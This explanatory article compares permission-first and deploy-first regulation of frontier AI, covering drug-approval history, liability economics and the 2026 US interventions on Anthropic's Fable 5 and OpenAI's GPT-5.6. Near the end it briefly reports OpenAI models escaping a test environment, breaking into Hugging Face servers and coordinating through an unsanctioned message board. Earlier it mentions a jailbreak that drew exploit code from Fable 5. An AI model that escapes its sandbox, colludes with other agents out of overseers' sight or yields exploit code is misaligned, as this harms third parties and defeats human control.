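# Permission first or deploy first: how to regulate the release of increasingly capable AI

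## What do "permission-first" and "permissionless" mean?

Lawmakers who want to limit the harm from a new product can choose a permission-first regime, in which nobody may deploy the product until an authority approves it. They can also choose a permissionless regime, in which anyone may deploy it and regulators and courts step in only afterwards, through liability, fines or an order to withdraw it. Lawyers and economists call control before deployment ex ante and control after deployment ex post. Most countries require permission for new medicines but not for most software. AI models started under the same rules as other software, and since 2023 legislators, companies and academics have argued over whether the most capable ones should need approval, as medicines do.

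### Three questions that separate the regimes

To classify a set of rules, one can ask who must act before deployment, who carries the burden of proof, and what happens if the authority stays silent.

Under permission-first rules, a product needs approval before release. A drug maker, for example, must run trials, submit a dossier and wait for a decision before selling a drug. Under permissionless rules, a company can release a product, such as a spreadsheet program, without doing any of this. The two approaches also differ in who bears the burden of proof. A developer seeking permission must show that the product is safe enough, so doubt counts against it. Where no permission is needed, doubt counts in the product's favour, because a regulator or an injured person must show harm. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016), which popularised the word "permissionless" in policy debate, puts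 the burden on whoever wants to restrict a technology in advance.

The effect of an agency's silence gets less attention, though it determines who suffers when the agency is slow. Before 1962, American drug law let a company sell a drug 60 days after filing with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the agency did not object, as Clarke recounts in *50 Years*. Since then, a drug has needed the agency's explicit approval, so an overworked reviewer who does nothing now keeps a drug off the market instead of letting it through.

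The strong form of permission-first is approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many other rules restrict entry to a market without producing any information about the product, such as a trading licence that requires only a fee and a form. Because the regulator can veto the product, firms have a reason to test it in the way the regulator wants, and the results can then justify a veto. Approval regulation works only where the regulator can identify the product and measure its risks.

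Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from the experiments and rather little from the agency's decision, so hiring more reviewers would address only a small part of it. The FDA's median time to approve a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 (Viscusi and Zeckhauser 2015, *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*), but the trials that precede this review often take years.

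### The steps between a ban and a lawsuit

Few rules sit at either extreme. The table runs from the strictest arrangement to the loosest.

| Regime | Before deployment | Who must prove what | If the authority stays silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing the developer does is enough | No proof suffices | Product stays off the market | A bazooka for private use |
| Approval | Developer tests, authority decides | Developer: that the product is safe and works | Product stays off the market | A new prescription drug |
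| Notification with a waiting period | Developer files and waits | Authority: that it has grounds to object in time | Product goes on sale | A US drug between 1938 and 1962 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Authority admits the product to a small supervised trial with real users and relaxes some rules | Developer: that the trial is safe enough | No trial | A payments app on a few thousand phones |
| Provisional authorisation | Authority allows sale on early evidence | Developer: part now, the rest by a deadline | Product stays off the market | A cancer drug that shrinks tumours, with survival data to follow |
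| Disclosure duty | Developer files or publishes set facts | Developer: that the facts are true | Product goes on sale | A listed company's quarterly report |
| Liability with withdrawal power | Nothing | Authority: that the product does harm | Product stays on sale | A toy that a safety agency can recall |
| Liability alone | Nothing | Injured person: harm, in court | No authority has a role | A book that libels someone |

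The table's order is approximate. A sandbox and a provisional authorisation both need the authority's approval, so by the test of silence they are stricter than notification. They are lower in the table because the authority requires less proof, and approval in a sandbox covers only a few users. Restricted trials also exist for products that are not yet on sale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States and fly under restrictions because even a test flight can kill people.

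Most real systems combine several of these steps, including American medicine, the usual model of permission-first. The FDA approves a drug for stated uses, but doctors may then prescribe it for other uses ("off-label") whose benefits and risks no authority has weighed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite an estimate that about half of anticancer chemotherapy drug use is off-label, and a study of 160 drugs in which 73% of off-label mentions had little or no scientific support. After approval, reports of adverse events can lead to new warnings or withdrawal. Of 548 new chemical entities that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 45 later acquired its most severe warning label and 16 were withdrawn from the market. Courts can also award damages. Fen/phen, an off-label combination for obesity that damaged heart valves, came off the market in 1997 and cost billions of dollars in damages.

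A country that requires approval for a product can still use liability and recalls, so an argument for liability is not by itself an argument against approval. Carpenter and Ezell make this point against writers who treat the tools as alternatives, but take no position on whether approval is the best regime even for drugs.

### False approval and false refusal

An authority can err by approving a harmful product (a false approval) or by blocking or delaying a good one (a false refusal). The statistical labels for these errors can be confusing because papers apply them differently. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call the approval of an unsafe drug a type II error, while Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call the approval of an ineffective one a Type I error. A permissionless regime cannot refuse anything in advance, but it can still produce something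 like a false refusal when an agency withdraws a good product or fear of lawsuits keeps one from being released.

The victims of false refusal are much harder to see. When an approved drug injures someone, the victim can be identified and may sue. When someone dies of a disease while a useful drug is still under review, not even the family can know whether the drug would have helped. Critics of the FDA have made this point for decades. In *Deadly Overcaution*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute asks how many people died yesterday waiting for a drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by FEE, a free-market foundation, uses the phrase "invisible graveyard". Both are advocacy pieces, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser reach much the same conclusion in an academic journal. They argue that the FDA gives too much weight to harm it causes by acting, partly because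 it wants to avoid blame.

Another critical page, *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, adds that false approvals correct themselves and false refusals do not. This is partly right, because a harmful drug leaves evidence once it is on sale, which a refused drug never does. But correcting a false approval by withdrawing the product does not help the people already hurt if the harm is hard to reverse, meaning that it continues or nobody can repair it after the product is gone.

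How much worse is one error than the other? Viscusi and Zeckhauser give a simple way to put the question. Let *s* be a patient's chance of survival without a drug, *i* the amount by which the drug raises it, *r* the amount by which side effects lower it, and *w* the weight on a death that the drug causes. The drug is worth taking when

*s* + *i* − *wr* > *s*, that is, when *i* > *wr*.

With *w* = 1.5, a 15% chance of being saved just balances a 10% chance of being killed. They favour *w* = 1, which gives a death caused the same weight as a death prevented. In their example, Zeckhauser's wife's doctors were reluctant to attempt a bone marrow transplant that killed 4% of patients, though they guessed, when pressed, that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. On those numbers, refusing makes sense only if *w* is above 2.5.

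Montazerhodjat and Lo show that no single standard of proof suits every disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo used US data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm from wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting a drug, then looked for the threshold with the lowest expected harm. It was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the conventional rule too strict, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which makes it slightly too lax. The exact figures depend on their estimates of harm, but it is easy to accept that the threshold should be looser for patients with no other hope, because they lose little by trying a drug that fails.

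### How developers release AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Anderljung and colleagues narrow the definition to models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The broader definition is more useful for comparing regimes because the two sides disagree about that danger.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. With hosted access, the file stays on the developer's computers and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the limits or switch the model off. In a staged release, the developer gives access to a small group and widens it step by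 step.

These choices affect which regimes are available. An order to withdraw a hosted model can take effect within hours. For an open-weight model, the same order reaches only the copies the authority can find, which leaves little besides liability. Developers can also lose control of weights they meant to restrict. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues note that within a week users had posted the file on several websites.

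### Where the ideas came from

Modern drug approval dates from the thalidomide disaster. Doctors prescribed thalidomide, a sedative, for morning sickness, and it caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved it, but Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, refused the US application because the safety data were inadequate.

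Kelsey stopped the drug under the older, weaker law, which let drugs through by default, though people often tell this as a story about the need for approval. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* attributes 17 affected American births to thalidomide, which the company had given to 1,200 physicians to try on patients without the agency's knowledge. The old law was weak because it left such trials unregulated and relied on a reviewer to object in time. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a stalled bill, mainly about drug prices and advertising. After the scandal he brought it back with new provisions drafted by the FDA, and Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. Under the new law, a drug could no longer be approved just because the FDA hadn't objected. Companies also had to prove that a drug works, a requirement that went beyond the problems thalidomide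 had exposed, since it did work as a sedative.

The general case for precaution comes from environmental law. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle neither requires anyone to seek approval nor shifts the burden of proof to the developer, so it is less demanding than its critics often suppose. Unlike Rio, the Wingspread statement, from a 1998 academic conference, does not limit precaution to serious damage or cost-effective measures.

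Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued in his book against an even stronger version, in which developers must prove that an innovation will cause no harm at all. His main evidence was the success of the commercial internet, and he credited Vint Cerf, one of the network's designers, with tracing its economic benefits to permissionless innovation. Thierer still accepts precaution for harm that is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and gives the restrictions on uranium and bazookas as obvious examples. He applied the argument to AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), where he accepts precaution for autonomous weapons but holds that the vast majority of AI is nothing like them.

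Thierer and the Rio Declaration are therefore closer on irreversible catastrophe than their reputations suggest, but they disagree about how probable the harm must be. The Rio Declaration allows action on a serious threat while the science is unsettled, whereas Thierer wants the harm to be likely and near. Much of the dispute about frontier models is about this difference, because the worst harms people fear are severe and their probability is unknown.

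The 2023 calls for AI licensing concerned models that are now several generations old. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed "an FDA-like regulatory regime" for large-scale deployment in testimony to the Senate that May. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, also asked for licensing, and Carpenter and Ezell list Microsoft among those with similar proposals. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licensing. Libertarian writers, including Thierer, quickly opposed the idea.

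Anderljung and 23 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, worked out the licensing option in more detail. Developers could need a licence only to deploy a model, as with drugs, or also to develop one, since someone could steal a model before its release. They did not recommend licensing for the models of the day, which they thought did not yet appear to have capabilities that threatened public safety on a large scale. They reserved it for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate.

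## Which rules do frontier models face now?

No US federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 the US government forced two of the most capable models offline, one of them for 18 days, and persuaded another developer to limit a launch to customers whose names officials had seen. Most other governments, with China as the main exception, rely on disclosure and on powers they can use after release.

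### The executive order of June 2

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model can help a bank or hospital find and patch its own flaws, but it can also help an attacker break in. Anthropic therefore chose to give Mythos only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their strongest models until that summer, as CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

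Mythos worried officials in Washington, and on June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and a separate clause disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. Trump rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, over concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

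*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis from Just Security, points out that the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order sets no date for anyone else. Press reports often describe the period as a wait before public release. A developer and the government could agree to keep a model inside that circle indefinitely. The order also doesn't say what happens if the 30 days run out while the two sides still disagree. The Brennan Center thinks a developer could then go ahead, since the whole process is voluntary. If so, the default favours the developer, as it did in American drug law before 1962.

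The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists several ways the process could miss a dangerous model. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so they would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

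### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government directive received on June 12 barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

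The Commerce Department issued the directive under its power to control exports of sensitive technology. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit that later sued for the government's records, wrote in its complaint that the company had 90 minutes to comply and that the department had never before used this power to control access to an AI model.

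The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If this is right, the shutdown was close to a false refusal, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But the detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the finding as minor.

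Officials may also have wanted time to secure government systems. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, possibly within a few weeks. By that reasoning, a delay is useful even if the jailbreak was trivial, because it gives defenders time to patch.

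The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company also promised government testers early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, as well as staff to work with them and computing power for their research. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

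The June 12 order was technically a withdrawal rather than a refusal of permission, since Fable had already been on sale for three days. But Anthropic could not bring Fable back until officials agreed, which shows that a withdrawal can turn into a permission-first regime for that product.

### OpenAI's two-week preview

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, whose strongest version it calls Sol. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, wanted the company to launch it only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

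OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on June 26. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI sent the government the names of customers, and officials gave feedback. Sol had not reached the critical level for cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety policy. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

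On July 8 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and GPT-5.6 went on general release the next day, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman described the weeks of talks with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries as a "collaborative back and forth". Later in July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models.

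### A framework that only participants can read

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to write the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline. On August 3 a White House official declined to describe its contents, telling reporters that the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are the big ones, and that most developers of open-source models did not get a preview.

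It is unclear which models the framework covers. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as a review of models whose developers keep the code private, but sources told Axios that officials and companies had also discussed open-source models. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as publicly unknown, along with whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

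Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, the participants, the legal authority and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not for the classified tests. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, who had proposed an FDA-like regime to the Senate in 2023, read them and found that they revealed very little (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

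### Why critics call it licensing

People who disagree about most of AI policy have described this arrangement as licensing. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

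Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest version of the argument. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that OpenAI had good reason to treat its request as an order because it came within two weeks of Anthropic losing its best product in an evening. Conner also allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects that the president could use the same power, without publishing a reason, to hold back one company's model and let through a competitor's, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family has invested.

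Anthropic's history with the government makes this worry more concrete. In February the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract limits on the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that the export controls led people to ask whether this feud had played a part, which allies of the administration deny. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court upheld a parallel one in September.

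The government says there is no licence. The order disclaims one, and a White House official told CNBC that it does not provide approvals for releases by private companies. OpenAI's description of its preview as voluntary supports this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested otherwise when he lifted the controls, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", GovConWire reported.

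The critics' description fits what happened in June and July better than it fits the text of the order. Both companies waited for officials to agree before offering their models to everyone. If officials had not responded, the public would not have had access to either model. Doubt counted against release, since one jailbreak report was enough to take Fable offline. These are features of a permission-first regime. However, it was not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because no published rule specified which tests the companies had to pass or tied the decision to the results.

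The arrangement also has a weak legal basis. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The government avoided this problem in June by using export controls, but these affected American users only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A developer with reliable nationality checks could presumably have kept serving Americans. The system therefore depends a good deal on companies choosing not to fight it. Anthropic objected but complied, and its June 12 statement supports letting the government block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a transparent and fair process. Bills before Congress would replace the present arrangement with a statutory process of roughly this kind.

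### What other governments require

The table places the main systems on the scale from approval to liability. It separates what a developer must do before release from what an authority can do afterwards.

| System | Before release | After release | Nearest regime type |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Nothing by statute; developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access, and OpenAI waited for a go-ahead in June 2026 | Commerce Department can use export controls to cut off access | Withdrawal power, with approval in practice for some models |
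| California | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Developers report serious incidents within 15 days; fines up to $1 million per violation | Disclosure duty |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Developers report incidents within 72 hours; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure duty |
| European Union | Developers of the largest models test them, reduce serious risks and notify the European Commission | Commission can demand information, impose fines and require a recall | Disclosure duty with withdrawal power |
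| China | Providers of public services pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator | Regulators can order changes or suspend the service | Approval |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models; developers may let a state institute test them | General law on data, consumers and online safety | Liability, with voluntary testing |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. No state office has to approve the report on a new model, so a developer can publish the report and release the model on the same day. Under the law, the state can penalize a developer that breaks its own published safety framework, but cannot stop a release or order a recall.

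New York came closer to restricting deployment. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, so the bill set a safety standard rather than a licensing requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law too.

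The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross this threshold, which can happen during training, but may release the model without waiting for an answer. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly concerned delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, not these duties.

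Europe therefore has, on paper, a legal power to take a general-purpose model off the market, much like the one the US government improvised in June. Unlike in the US case, the Act states who may use the power and for what reasons, and a developer can challenge the decision in court.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. As in the United States, the procedure is stricter in practice than its official name suggests. A chatbot provider normally cannot launch until the regulator has accepted the filing, which makes it closer to approval. Providers test their models against banks of questions, many of them about political and other forbidden content, so approval is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone attack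 a power grid. The measures exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in mainland China.

Britain has relied on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, but cannot block them. Anthropic says the institute was among the bodies that tested Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

Rules that begin at release can miss harm that happens earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy cites an independent investigation which found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A requirement to get a licence before deployment would have applied too late to prevent this, and there was no product on the market to recall. California's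 law reaches slightly beyond release by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, but developers don't need the state's approval before they start testing.

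## What is the case for deploying first and correcting afterwards?

People who want to deploy first argue that nobody can find all the faults or uses of a general technology before the public has it. They say that holding a model back delays its benefits and removes little of the danger. Their argument depends on courts and regulators correcting whatever goes wrong, and economists have worked out in some detail when courts and regulators can do this.

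### Learning from use

Thierer argues in an essay for the Technology Liberation Front that precautionary rules block products over harms that never happen, and miss harms that nobody foresaw and only experience reveals. He also worries that rules written in advance stay in force after the reasons for them are gone, and cites a 2017 Deloitte survey that found 68% of US federal regulations had never been updated. He would handle the harms that do occur through existing law: injury suits, class actions, contract law, consumer protection and agencies' power to order recalls.

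Dean Ball applied the argument to frontier models in June 2026, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He thinks developers can't make models safe by reasoning alone, just as no one could have invented the cybersecurity industry when software was new. Ball disliked some of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable but accepts that caution was probably right at first. He expects that data from many real users would have let Anthropic loosen them safely.

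Fable's history partly supports him. Anthropic dealt with the jailbreak while the model was offline, so it needed someone to report the fault but did not need the public. However, ordinary users quickly find faults like the extra false alarms that followed.

Second, Ball argues that a general-purpose technology brings benefits only when it spreads, because people discover what it is for by using it. In defence, for example, a hospital outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos to find security flaws in its software, while an attacker could try a foreign model. Ball also fears that if only a few organisations have the best models, they will be the ones that already hold the most power, including the federal government. The point about defence is weaker than it looks, though, because wide access helps defenders only if they fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The kind of head start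 officials may have wanted in June might help defenders more.

Delay also costs developers money. They earn back much of the cost of training a model in the few months before rivals catch up, so Ball considers every lost week serious. He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, and the loss he describes falls first on companies like it. The public loses too, but its losses are hard to count, like the deaths of patients who waited for a drug.

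In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raises more practical objections. He notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers often produce new models within months. He expects officials to use a veto against companies they dislike, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. He adds that an American rule would leave foreign developers free to publish open-weight models. He would rather spend the effort on repairing insecure software and on government testing without a veto.

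Castro also compares models to speech, which American law punishes after publication instead of licensing beforehand. This comparison seems the weakest part of his case, because a model working as an agent can carry out an attack, not just describe one.

All three see a role for law. Thierer makes an exception for catastrophes, and Castro wants more government testing. Ball calls the security concerns serious and proposes that licensed private auditors certify developers, who might get some protection from lawsuits in return. They disagree with the other side mostly about whether remedies after release are strong enough.

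### When can lawsuits replace permission?

The standard economic answer comes from Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He named four things that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, but that activities with large hazards to health or the environment need direct rules as well. By this reasoning, liability suits some of the harms frontier AI could cause, while others also need direct rules.

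When firms understand their own risks better than officials do, that is a reason to prefer liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. AI developers plausibly have this advantage. Ball writes that nobody he knows in the Trump administration has frontier AI experience, and that staff at the government's testing centre reportedly spent much of the spring under a stop-work order. But he also argues that developers themselves learn what a model can do only after people use it, which limits their advantage. Officials may also know things that developers do not, such as the results of classified hacking tests. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a rule can compensate when firms underestimate a danger that only the regulator can see.

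People harmed by AI do sue. AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, very few of which involved businesses that merely use AI.

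A publisher knows whom to sue when a developer copies its books. A water company would have a harder time if a criminal used an open-weight model to help break into its systems, because it would have to find out which model the criminal used and then persuade a court that the developer shares the blame. Shavell makes the same point about pollution, where victims may not sue because the harm is widely spread or hard to trace to its source. The growth in lawsuits is therefore good evidence that liability works for copying and privacy, but poor evidence that it works for sabotage.

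Liability is usually cheaper to run than an approval system, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, while an approval agency must examine every product. This difference matters less for frontier models. Only a handful of companies make them, so an agency's budget would probably be small compared with the cost of delay.

### A firm that cannot pay

The remaining factor, ability to pay, does the most damage to the case for relying on lawsuits. In Shavell's model a firm spends *x* on care, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. An accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises

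*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

The firm, however, can lose no more than its assets, *y*, and it loses them only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*. It therefore minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*).

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion sells a product that could cause a loss of $1,000 billion. Even if a lawsuit is certain, the firm weighs only one hundredth of that loss, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If an extra round of testing costs $50 million and lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $1 billion to society, twenty times its cost, but only $10 million to the firm, so the firm skips it. If the chance of a lawsuit is one half, the test is worth only $5 million to the firm.

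Some AI developers are worth far more than $10 billion, which narrows the gap. A firm worth $500 billion would take half the loss into account. But much of that value depends on business that investors expect the firm to do in future, and it could vanish after a disaster, before the victims collect anything. Small developers that build on someone else's open-weight model have much less to lose.

Shavell concludes that regulation is better than liability only in some cases. The regulator in his model cannot tell firms apart, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability alone is best when firms can pay in full and victims always sue, and regulation alone is enough when either condition fails badly enough. Between these cases, he would use both and set a lower safety standard than regulation alone would need, because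 the threat of a lawsuit makes the riskier firms do more than the standard requires.

Defenders of liability have two main replies. One is punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. If victims sue only one time in four, a court can restore the firm's incentive by making it pay four times the harm. But this does not help when the firm could not pay even for the harm itself. If $10 billion would ruin a firm, an award of $4,000 billion deters it no more than one of $1,000 billion.

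Courts could try to collect earlier by adding a charge for the possible catastrophe to smaller cases that the firm can afford. If a certain kind of carelessness caused a thousand minor accidents for every $1 trillion disaster, adding $1 billion to the damages in each minor case would make the firm face the full expected loss, as long as it could pay. But the court would have to estimate that ratio for a disaster that has never happened, and the scheme fails if the first accident is the disaster.

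The other reply is compulsory insurance. An insurer has more money than most firms and its own reasons to inspect them. If it can see how careful a developer is and set the premium to match, full insurance gives the developer the right incentive. If it cannot, compulsory cover may make the developer less careful, since the insurer now pays for the harm. Insurers' funds are also limited, and in the example a $40 billion policy would raise the share of the loss that counts toward the developer's incentives only from 1% to 5%.

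### Do insurers cover AI?

Insurers are currently more eager to exclude AI than to cover it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general business liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal describes three versions, the broadest of which removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The insurer Berkley went further with what it calls an absolute exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It applies to any actual or alleged "use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to wording quoted by the law blog Policyholder Pulse.

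It is unclear how many policies now contain such wording. The standard exclusion is optional, and Jones Day (2026), another law firm, thinks that cyber or property policies may still pay for some AI losses. In July one of the exclusion's writers told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting it. In September most insurers' policies did not mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue about a claim after the loss. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

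Some companies see a business opportunity in the gaps in AI cover. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes a start-up that wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. This is close to what defenders of compulsory insurance hope for, on a very small scale. Erin Kenneally, an industry expert, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells evidence to help insurers price the risk, so she has an interest in drawing attention to these gaps, but the new exclusions support her claim.

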